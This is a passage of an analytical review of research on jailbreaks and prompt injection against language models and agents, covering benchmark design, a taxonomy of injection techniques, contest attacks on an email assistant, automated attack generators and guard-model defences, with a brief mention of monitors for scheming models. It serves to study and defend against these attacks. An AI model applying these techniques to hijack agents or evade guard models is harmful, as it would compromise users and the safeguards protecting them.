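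The number of attempts also matters. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led an attack that uses a fictional scenario by 32 points. The rewriting attack trailed by 50 points after the researchers let each attack produce up to five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. In another test, they sent a model each request 100 times without a jailbreak, and the stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes.

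A benchmark that fixes the judge and the number of attempts prevents these particular reversals within one edition. Comparisons between editions are still difficult. The gap on the MLCommons benchmark fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

The team couldn't always match the published success rates of known attacks, although attacks that have already worked should be easier to reproduce. Some attacks were several years old and had originally been tested on weaker models, while others had been optimized for one model and didn't transfer to other models. The original papers also defined success in different ways.

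Another advantage is control over what becomes public. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, taxonomy and overall results, but only authorized reviewers can see which attacks it uses, the finished prompts and the code. This makes misuse harder and keeps developers from training on the test itself, but it also keeps outsiders from rerunning the benchmark or checking whether its attacks are typical. Developers can still train on the techniques, which are public by design.

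The main objection to fixed sets is that attackers change their methods. In a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, Anthropic warned that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security." Damianakis and Psounis quote this warning in the *AUTOPI* paper. They also report, from the same card, that training a model to recognize injections in its tools' output made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

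Research on jailbreaks also supports that finding about hardening. Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that training a model on attacks protects it least against attacks unlike the ones it trained on. The best-known evidence about measurement is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which, as mentioned earlier, found that most of twelve defenses failed once attackers adapted.

Known attacks are still useful tests. A system that fails against them has a real weakness, and anyone can look up how to exploit it. Passing is much weaker evidence, especially when the developer could have trained on the same techniques.

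### Which techniques the benchmarks contain

Even if attackers never adapted, a set of known attacks might not match the ones people use. Checking this requires describing attacks from many sources in the same terms. Damianakis and Psounis did this for prompt injection with PIAtlas, the taxonomy from their *SoK* paper. The taxonomy's six classes also guide their automated attacker.

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which made up almost half of the 868,374 records. The remaining 444,498 attack instructions are the largest such collection that they know of, but 94% come from contests and public hacking games. To keep these from dominating, they labeled two smaller groups, 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from one contest, LLMail-Inject. A template is an attack with its specific request removed, so the labels describe only how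 the attack works.

A language model assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. To check the labels, the first author labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The author and the model agreed on the full set of classes for 87.3% of the templates, but on the full set of techniques for only 56%, so conclusions about classes are more reliable than conclusions about single techniques. No second person labeled the templates, so the study doesn't measure how much two people would differ.

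A template can belong to several classes, so the columns in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the attacker manipulates | Benchmark templates (%) | Contest templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35.3 | 75.6 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5.4 | 68.7 |
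| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29.5 | 66.6 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8.4 | 11.8 |

In the earlier recipe website example, a prank command in a foreign language counts as obfuscation. The taxonomy would not cover a prankster who adds bananas to the recipes without giving a command, because it classifies only injected instructions.

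Four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defenses for AI agents (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each cover only two to four of the six classes. Even this slightly overstates their coverage, because a class counts if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. AgentDojo, for example, reaches four classes because three of its 36 templates involve obfuscation. None of the four benchmarks contains scenario framing, so a defense could do well on all of them without facing an attack that changes the model's supposed role or situation.

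Only two sources cover all six classes with genuine injections, and they have just 154 and 20 templates. Template count is a poor measure of variety here. ASB's 2,000 templates come from combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and they cover only two classes.

ASB also distorts the table's benchmark column because it supplies 43% of the templates. Without ASB, the share of templates with social engineering rises from 29.5% to about 52%, much closer to the contest's 66.6%. Obfuscation rises only from 5.4% to about 9.5%, and structural spoofing falls slightly, to about 32%. The contrast between the benchmarks and the contest is therefore robust for obfuscation and structural spoofing but much weaker for social engineering.

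### What contest entrants tried

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant, in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each attack was an email meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses and trigger the sending tool with the right details. Participants submitted 461,640 attempts, of which 208,095 were distinct.

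About 29,000 of the distinct entries triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 also got past the defenses. Damianakis and Psounis, who count duplicates differently, put the success rate at 1.4% of distinct entries. The figure of about 2% combines this contest with another, where 4.9% succeeded. The contest column therefore mostly describes what people tried rather than what worked, although it leans toward partial successes because the templates came from a set that included every first-phase entry known to have triggered the tool.

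Contest templates also combined more classes of manipulation. About 77% used three or more, compared with 23% of the benchmark templates. Damianakis and Psounis infer that people who face a live defense turn to disguising the instruction and faking its source. That seems likely, but the comparison pools entries against different defenses and includes no entrants who faced no defense. The target model also influenced the attacks. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, direct instructions worked on one of the two models in the contest, while the other required an email that seemed to fit the assistant's task.

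The entrants weren't criminals, and they worked under unusual conditions. The organizers told them how the defenses worked, reported which parts of each attempt had succeeded, didn't penalize failures and offered prizes. The organizers also set the goal, whereas a thief would choose a target and a goal for profit and might lose access after a few clumsy attempts. But the entrants couldn't see the assistant's replies or its internal instructions, which is realistic for someone who can only send an email.

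In the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked both the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. Participants therefore had to try something new, at least in their wording, a requirement few benchmarks impose.

Old contest attacks still worked on newer models. Of those that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed, 32% worked on Meta SecAlign and 47% on GPT-5 mini. Meta SecAlign was trained specifically to resist prompt injection and had let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. The greater variety of the contest attacks may explain their success, as Abdelnabi and colleagues argue. Selection may also contribute, because contestants keep submitting entries until some work, while a template set contains whatever its authors thought of.

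Abdelnabi and colleagues also used the contest to generate new attacks. They had a language model sort successful second-phase entries into twelve families of technique, then write 500 new prompts that imitated those techniques rather than the entries' wording. Ninety of the prompts (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2.

### What website authors and disclosed incidents add

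Contest entries are also very different from the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. The researchers assigned one or more purposes to each of 15,387 injections, 12,075 of them from the Common Crawl archive. Of the total, 8,894 were meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce garbage, and 1,521 were meant to promote something or influence its reputation. Many others were defensive, with 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text and 3,096 meant to expose AI bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data.

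Few of these injections seem to work. In 5,200 trials, thirteen models complied at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% or less when given it with its structure intact. A test set that copied the web would therefore consist mainly of weak attacks by people with no interest in theft, and its low success rate would be weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

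The web data can't show whether obfuscation and structural spoofing are rare outside contests, because none of the eight techniques Khodayari and colleagues labeled corresponds to either class. Their search for known phrases would also miss instructions written in code or with disguised spelling.

Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, all involving real products. Every one used instruction manipulation and five used structural spoofing, but only one used obfuscation, or two counting a documented variant. None used more than three classes of technique. In many, the clever part was the delivery, such as hiding the text from human readers. The incidents look more like the benchmarks than the contest in their use of obfuscation.

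Thirteen incidents are too few to estimate the mix of attacks, and most came from security researchers who stopped once they had shown that an attack worked. Attackers have no reason to disguise an attack on an undefended product. The contest may be a better guide to what attackers would do once products have the contest's defenses.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that a benchmark report how much of each class it contains, cover all six classes with several templates, and include attacks from people who faced a live defense. Readers could then see which kinds of attack a good score doesn't cover, though the benchmark still wouldn't be representative of any particular attackers.

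### What realistic attacks change

Realism can affect results other than the success rate. A successful jailbreak may still leave the attacker with a less capable model, because the model has to work through the disguise as well as answer the question. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax, and a developer might count it as protection if it is large.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax with 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty program or at government AI institutes, whereas earlier studies had mostly used attacks from academic papers. The researchers scored the jailbroken models' answers to multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best,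 much as a persistent attacker presumably would.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for the most advanced models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making them much less capable.

The evidence suggests that the low figure is due more to the models than to the more realistic jailbreaks. The same collection of jailbreaks reduced the weakest model's performance about four times as much as the strongest model's, and in a sample of transcripts the stronger models could decode disguises that the weakest could not. One well-known academic attack caused almost no loss of performance on any model, so academic attacks aren't always more damaging. The averages also pool jailbreaks from all sources, so they can't show how much the testers' experience mattered.

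The test questions may matter more than the source of the jailbreaks. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task, the average loss was 40%. Testing a realistic jailbreak on an unrealistic task could therefore give the wrong estimate of what an attacker would gain.

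How natural an attack looks affects how well defenses work. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that on AgentDojo, whose attacks follow simple templates, a basic text classifier cuts the attack success rate to 8%. Contest emails often resembled ordinary business mail, and text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks. A language model used as a judge caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it.

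Natural appearance can't explain the whole difference between the AgentDojo and contest figures, because they measure different things and the contest's attackers knew which defenses they faced. But a detector that has learned the telltale features of template attacks could easily miss a malicious email that reads like a colleague asking for a favor.

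## Jailbreaks collected from users and recombined

A generator can also combine imitation with exploration by putting together parts of attacks that people have already used in new ways. The best-known example is WildTeaming, a system that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced along with a training dataset, WildJailbreak. The models it attacked are long out of date, so its success rates are now mostly of historical interest, but later work still uses its data.

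### Where the parts came from

The jailbreak parts came from two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Unlike contest entrants, these users had no instructions to attack anything. The researchers took single-turn conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts on a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful response. This removed plain requests that even this model refused, but probably also attacks too complicated for it to follow.

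The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then labeled every prompt in the set with the tactics it used, defining any new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped them by the similarity of their definitions into 5,688 clusters.

The clusters aren't techniques in the sense used so far. Many describe style, format or genre. Their number depends on how GPT-4 worded the definitions and how similar two definitions had to be to count as one.

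The paper concludes that users' prompts contain a richer set of tactics than other sources, such as a collection of 666 published jailbreak templates, which had 510 clusters. That may be true, but 16,854 user prompts would contain more clusters than 666 templates even if both collections were equally varied. Dividing by the number of prompts reverses the ranking, with 0.77 clusters per template and 0.34 per user prompt, but this favors the smaller collection because new prompts repeat known tactics more often as a collection grows. A fair test would compare samples of equal size.

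### One success or several

To make an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and has a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using them. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. In a test on a small model, the filters didn't change the share of requests that eventually succeeded, but they cut the average number of attempts from 3.64 to 2.46.

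The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target's response. They tested both methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, against targets that included GPT-4.

| Result on GPT-4 | WildTeaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one successful attack | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Average attempts needed for it | 8.61 | 9.64 |
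| Average success at finding one to five distinct attacks | 60.1% | 44.9% |
| Clusters of tactics in all successful attacks | 39 | 29 |
| Average similarity of all successful attacks | 0.530 | 0.538 |

The first row is practically a tie, since 1.3% of 159 requests is two requests. The third row shows a real difference. It is the average

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5}{5}$$

where *p*₁ is the share of requests for which the method finds at least one successful attack in thirty attempts, *p*₂ the share for which it finds at least two distinct ones, and so on. Suppose two methods both find one attack for 80% of requests. If the first method's shares then fall to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, it scores 60%. If the second method's fall to 60%, 40%, 30% and 15%, it scores 45%, although the two look identical to a tester who stops at the first success.

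Two attacks count as distinct here if a language model's numerical representations of their texts differ enough, even if the attacks work the same way. The number of tactics is closer to what a tester wants to know, and WildTeaming leads on that count by about the same proportion, 39 to 29. The average similarity of all the successful attacks is almost the same for both methods. The paper's summary reports up to 4.6 times as many diverse, successful attacks as earlier methods, but on GPT-4 WildTeaming found about 1.3 times as many as PAIR.

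WildTeaming chose tactics partly at random, but included one in every attack because PAIR's instructions also mention it. Without that tactic, its score for several distinct attacks on a smaller model fell from 86.8% to 80.5%, still well above PAIR's 56.1%.

### Training on the recombined attacks

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 examples of four kinds: plain harmful requests, harmful requests rewritten by WildTeaming, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests rewritten with the same tactics, which makes them look like jailbreaks. The researchers mixed samples of this data with general training data and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

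They then tested it on recombined attacks held out from WildJailbreak and on DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates written by people. The table also shows how often each version refused harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

| Training data | Held-out WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | DAN attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless look-alikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data, with its original refusals | 60.4 | 49.7 | 1.6 |
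| General data and all four kinds | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| General data and both rewritten kinds | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| General data and rewritten harmful requests | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| General data and both harmful kinds | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| General data and older public safety data | 67.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |

Training on all four kinds of examples protected the model almost completely from WildJailbreak's own attacks and fairly well from the DAN attacks, which people wrote. Versions trained only on harmful examples did best on WildJailbreak's attacks, but they let through about three times as many DAN attacks as the version trained on everything. They also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. They had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style instead of the harmful request inside it.

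A developer who tested only on held-out output from the generator would therefore have chosen the wrong version. Testing on the look-alikes exposes this fault, and training on them mostly fixes it.

The DAN attacks come from a different source but may use the same tactics, since people who chatted with the logged models may well have pasted in the same popular templates. Unlike the stricter malware tests, none of these tests was restricted to attacks that appeared after the training data.

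The last row of the table is surprising, because the older safety data included material from the DAN collection itself. The researchers suspect that the responses in the older data were poor training examples. If so, WildJailbreak's advantage comes from better responses as well as better attacks.

### Learning which combinations work

WildTeaming chooses combinations at random and does not learn from its successes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random draw with a small neural network that predicts which combinations will succeed and improves its predictions after each attempt. It uses WildTeaming's data, which allow more than eight trillion combinations of one request and two tactics.

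The network can favor combinations with a high predicted chance of success or make more attempts with those whose predictions are less certain. The researchers tested both settings in 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, with one tactic per attack.

| | Random choice | Learner that explores more | Learner that exploits more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
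| Different tactics among the successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The exploring learner succeeded more often than random choice and produced a wider range of requests and tactics, with little or no increase in similarity between its attacks. The exploiting learner succeeded about five times as often as random choice, but its attacks resembled each other more.

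Part of its success probably came from choosing easier requests. It made 4,500 successful attacks from only 1,052 requests, or about four per request, while random choice rarely succeeded twice with the same one. Zymet and colleagues also observe that it narrowed its choice of requests much more than its tactics. They infer that the targets guard against certain subjects more than against certain tactics.

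In a second experiment, on HarmBench, the learner couldn't choose the request. It succeeded on 93.4% of requests against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. But it had up to 150 attempts per request, and the comparison had no random-choice baseline. If random attempts each worked 8.8% of the time and were independent, 150 of them would almost always include a success. The real rate on HarmBench may be lower, but without that baseline the experiment doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

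A network trained against the weaker Mistral-7B also succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B in its exploiting setting, without further training. However, all of its attacks still use tactics from the 2024 collection. The researchers say other systems can learn tactics from scratch.

They measured how well the attacks worked but not whether training on them protects a system. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts, on the output of an evolving attack generator. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard tested.

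### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

Recombination would be a very good strategy if future jailbreaks were mostly rearrangements of past ones, and much of the literature describes jailbreaks this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that a jailbreak usually combines several techniques, and in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators found more than one technique in most of the jailbreak conversations they labeled. Recombination also works for attackers. *MT-JailBench* (2026) combined components of two published attacks, and the result had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents searching for better attack algorithms made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing methods, and rarely came up with new ideas.

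Dabas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks generally recombine skills from earlier ones. They studied 32 attack papers published over two years. They used language models to extract the skills in attacks from before a cut-off date, condensed these into a smaller dictionary, and tried to describe later attacks as combinations of a few entries. The descriptions fit well, and they fit better as the dictionary covered more skills.

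Some of that improvement is automatic. Let *D* be a dictionary and *D′* a larger one that contains it. If *e* is the error of the best description of an attack *x* that uses at most *k* entries, then

$$e_k(x, D') \;\le\; e_k(x, D)$$

because every description available in *D* is also available in *D′*. Adding entries can't make the best description worse, even if the entries have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

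Very general dictionary entries make the problem worse. In the earlier recipe example, adding bananas to the recipes was a new method, but an entry like "changes what the assistant reads" would make it look old. A good fit therefore means little unless the dictionary fits badly where it should, for example on prompts that aren't attacks.

The same choice affects any count of shared parts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 26 published attacks on a common software framework and found that an average of 82.5% of each attack's code belonged to the framework. That is useful for maintenance, but an attack's one original idea could be in the remaining 17.5%.

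Training experiments are a better test of the claim than the fit of the descriptions, because a dictionary that could explain any attack without predicting new ones wouldn't help a model resist later attacks. Dabas and colleagues report that covering more skills improved resistance to unseen attacks, even with the same number of training examples.

More variety doesn't always help, though. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared guard models trained on one additional kind of failure with guards trained on several. The broader training reliably improved detection of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but made little difference or hurt performance on some other test sets. These kinds of failure are less alike than different jailbreaks are, which may be why adding them helped less consistently.

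Dated jailbreaks, like dated malware, can be used to test whether a detector trained on early attacks catches later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of the later jailbreaks, so those must have had something in common with the early ones.

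Because the jailbreaks changed gradually, the detector could keep up by retraining every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%.

The dataset probably exaggerates how slowly jailbreaks change. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks come from only 76 templates from one website. The researchers sampled these templates repeatedly according to user votes and paired each copy with a different harmful request, so after a popular template first appeared, the detector would receive it many more times. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it, and it excludes jailbreaks produced by computer search.

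Some of those computer-generated jailbreaks got past the retrained detector. A detector that labels its own training data can't learn from an attack it never flags. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that checks whether a suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other requests known to be harmful, regardless of how the prompt looks. When both systems flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the second missed 4.1% of ordinary jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some of the unfamiliar ones.

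### Imitating an attack as soon as it appears

The case for imitation is strongest when it doesn't have to predict anything. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who waits for a new jailbreak, uses a language model to generate many variants of it, and trains a guard model on them.

They tested this with six published jailbreak strategies and three target models. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy and generated 1,000 variants from it. The researchers then attacked with new prompts of the same type and with altered versions of each strategy that the defender hadn't seen. For instance, they changed the encoding or added another disguise.

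Fine-tuning the guard worked best of the five methods tested. With one example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the versions the defender had seen and by 93.6% for the altered ones, and the guard refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before. That left 0.4% of the original success rate for the familiar versions and 6.4% for the altered ones, so a small change to a strategy made an attack about sixteen times as likely to succeed. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, did nearly as well on familiar versions but lost much more of its effect on altered ones.

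Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was 12% when the guard trained on repeated copies of the single example and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. In the malware studies, by contrast, adding more generated examples stopped helping beyond a certain point. The findings are compatible because Peng and colleagues started from one example, and the benefit they found might also level off beyond 1,000 variants.

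All six strategies were in the training data, so the study doesn't show what happens when a new one appears. The method is meant to stop a new strategy only after someone has noticed an attack that uses it, and the benchmark assumes that a defender can recognize harmful output once the model has produced it.

Noticing a new jailbreak may take longer than fixing it. Suppose one succeeds fifty times a day, goes unnoticed for ten days, and takes one more day to fix. Of its 550 successes, halving the time to fix it would prevent 25, while halving the time to notice it would prevent 250.

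Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage. Rapid response suits cases where attackers need many answers, or where they test a jailbreak on something minor first. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which works best if well-meaning people find the same ones as attackers. Anthropic lists a bug bounty program and several rapid response options among its safeguards, and pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

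The jailbreaks a defender collects are another weak point. *Rapid Poison* (2026) finds that an attacker who tampers with them can cause severe failures in the retrained guard.

### Rapid response in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the security company Sangfor has used in its guard product since April 2026. In the first two months, 15 new threats needed a response, and the system resolved 14 of them without human engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate the training examples are weak in such languages, so the defense was weak in them too.

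Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. Those hours start when staff begin to confirm the threat. The system also needs at least thirty examples, so by then the attack has usually been circulating for a while, or someone has searched for it.

The deployment also tests whether training on earlier threats prepares a guard for later ones. Ming and colleagues published scores for six of the threats: three new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that the guard had never trained on. The table gives the F1 score (0 to 100) for each threat, in the order the system handled them.

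| Threat | Original guard | Guard trained on all earlier threats | Guard trained on this threat too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second new technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third new technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

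Training on the earlier threats raised the score for the next one by 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat itself raised it by a further 11 to 74 points. Even if the third technique was built from familiar parts, a guard trained on the first two still handled it poorly.

This is evidence against the idea that parts of old attacks prepare a system for new ones, but it isn't a fair test of wide coverage. A guard trained on two new techniques has been exposed to far fewer parts than the dictionary in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* contains, and no combination of techniques would prepare it for a new subject. The threats are also a biased sample because the company responded only to those that had already got past its guard, so the table leaves out new jailbreaks that the guard stopped at once.

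Once the guard had trained on a technique, what it learned carried over to attacks from other sources. For each technique, the researchers also tested the final guard on a set reproduced from an academic attack, which the system had never trained on, and it scored between 92 and 97.

Ming and colleagues compared their system with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. In its own tests, AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance against a new wave of jailbreaks after a median of two updates. In the Sangfor tests, it came fairly close on all three new techniques. But it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because those prompts didn't look unusual, so its fast retraining didn't help against them.

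### Generating jailbreaks before they appear

IMAGINE is meant to fill the gap between ordinary safety training data and real jailbreaks, so that a model is trained on similar text before a new jailbreak appears. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests so that their purpose is less obvious. They then trained six successive versions of it, rewarding each for staying on the subject while producing text unlike the output of the versions before it.

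The researchers trained three small models on 3,000 of these examples, on existing safety datasets, or on both, and attacked them with five published methods. These are the attack success rates for two of the methods on two of the models.

| Training data | GPTFuzz, Qwen2.5 (%) | GPTFuzz, Llama 3.1 (%) | ReNeLLM, Qwen2.5 (%) | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
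| IMAGINE only | 90 | 4 | 92 | 78 |
| Existing dataset (Anthropic-HH) | 100 | 34 | 100 | 30 |
| Existing dataset and simple rewrites | 94 | 34 | 100 | 46 |
| Existing dataset and IMAGINE | 10 | 6 | 82 | 14 |

Adding IMAGINE's examples to the existing dataset nearly eliminated successful GPTFuzz attacks on both models. Adding the same number of simple rewrites had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. This is good evidence that deliberately different examples can be better training data than simple rewrites.

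IMAGINE's results are much weaker against ReNeLLM. Liu and colleagues say that IMAGINE outperforms the other datasets on every model and attack, but on Llama 3.1 the existing dataset alone cut ReNeLLM's success rate to 30%, while IMAGINE alone left it at 78%. On the third model, Llama 3.2, adding IMAGINE to the existing dataset raised ReNeLLM's success rate from 56% to 72%. These results are odd because they cite ReNeLLM as an example of the approach they wanted IMAGINE to simulate.

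IMAGINE's texts are poor attacks. They succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time on the three untrained models, while ReNeLLM succeeded every time. Using them in a robustness test would have made the models look far safer than they were. As training data, they still gave strong protection against some much more effective attacks.

The study doesn't show whether this works against jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet. All five test methods were public before the researchers built IMAGINE, and its first stage learned from disguised requests produced by another automated attacker. Liu and colleagues say this starting material may not capture how real attacks evolve. In a stricter test, researchers would freeze the generated data, wait for new jailbreaks, and then compare a model trained on that data with one whose developers get a single real example and a day to respond.

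## Many successful attacks, few distinct techniques

Developers often harden an AI agent against prompt injection by running an attack generator against it and training the agent on every attack that works. A generator that succeeds more often usually supplies more attacks for training, but this does not necessarily make the agent more robust. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained on attacks from two published generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. In three of four comparisons, the agent trained on the more successful generator's attacks was easier to hijack. They suspect that the generators found a few techniques that worked and kept rewording them.

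### Two generators and one small model

Both generators are language models that write attacks. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to write attacks similar to those that worked. He and colleagues ran the generators against Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent, on 560 tasks. Each task pairs a user's request with something an attacker wants the agent to do.

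PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, although its default settings gave it twice as many attempts (32,000 against 16,000). Both produced many working attacks per broken task, about 19 on average for PISmith and 23 for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained the model to resist attacks, using each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for completing the user's request without carrying out the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to act on attacked data the way the original model had acted on clean data. They repeated the whole procedure with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

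They tested the hardened agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, with three held-out attacks. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the structure of a conversation. The other two are adaptive and use a language model to revise each attack up to about 250 times. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column is for PIPETTE's own generator, described below.

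| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

### What forty tasks can show

The largest difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer, 47.5% against 27.5%, amounts to eight tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a trade-press report on the study, points this out and calls the test small. If the two results came from separate random samples of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

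$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.106$$

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. The true difference could be zero or twice what the researchers observed.

Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence that one is more robust depends on how many tasks both failed. If one agent failed 11 tasks and the other failed those same 11 plus eight more, two equally robust agents would produce a difference that lopsided only 0.8% of the time. If the agents failed entirely different tasks, the split is 19 to 11, and equally robust agents would produce a split at least that uneven 20% of the time. He and colleagues report only totals, so the overlap is unknown.

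The tasks are also not independent. The researchers took ten from each of AgentDojo's four groups, choosing tasks where simple fixed attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Because they picked these in order of ID number, all ten tasks in one group have the same attacker goal, and the whole set has only 17 different goals. An agent that learns to refuse one goal could therefore pass several tasks at once. Since the set includes only tasks where attacks had already worked, the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks, and the researchers call the test a stress test for this reason.

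PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but this adds little evidence. All but one of the differences are only one or two tasks, and if each comparison were a coin toss, PISmith's collection would do worse in at least three of the four 31% of the time. The two generators also performed about equally on Llama, breaking 27% and 25% of the training tasks and producing 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Only the two comparisons on Qwen3-4B were between a much larger collection and a smaller one, and their results went in opposite directions.

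These results support the researchers' claim that more successful attacks don't guarantee a more robust agent. PISmith's collection had two-thirds more attacks and covered twice as many tasks, yet the agent trained on it did better by one task with fine-tuning and worse by eight with reinforcement learning. The results are weak evidence that a larger collection makes an agent worse.

Some of the hardened agents were hard to hijack partly because they had become worse at completing any task, including an attacker's. Fine-tuning on either collection cut the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that the Llama agent completed from 40% to about 16%.

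### Why a generator repeats itself

When a generator settles on a narrow set of outputs, researchers call it mode collapse. The way these generators learn makes this likely. The training method behind both of them scores each attack against other attempts at the same task:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *r* over the group. If two of ten attempts work, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success scores 2 and each failure scores −0.5. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

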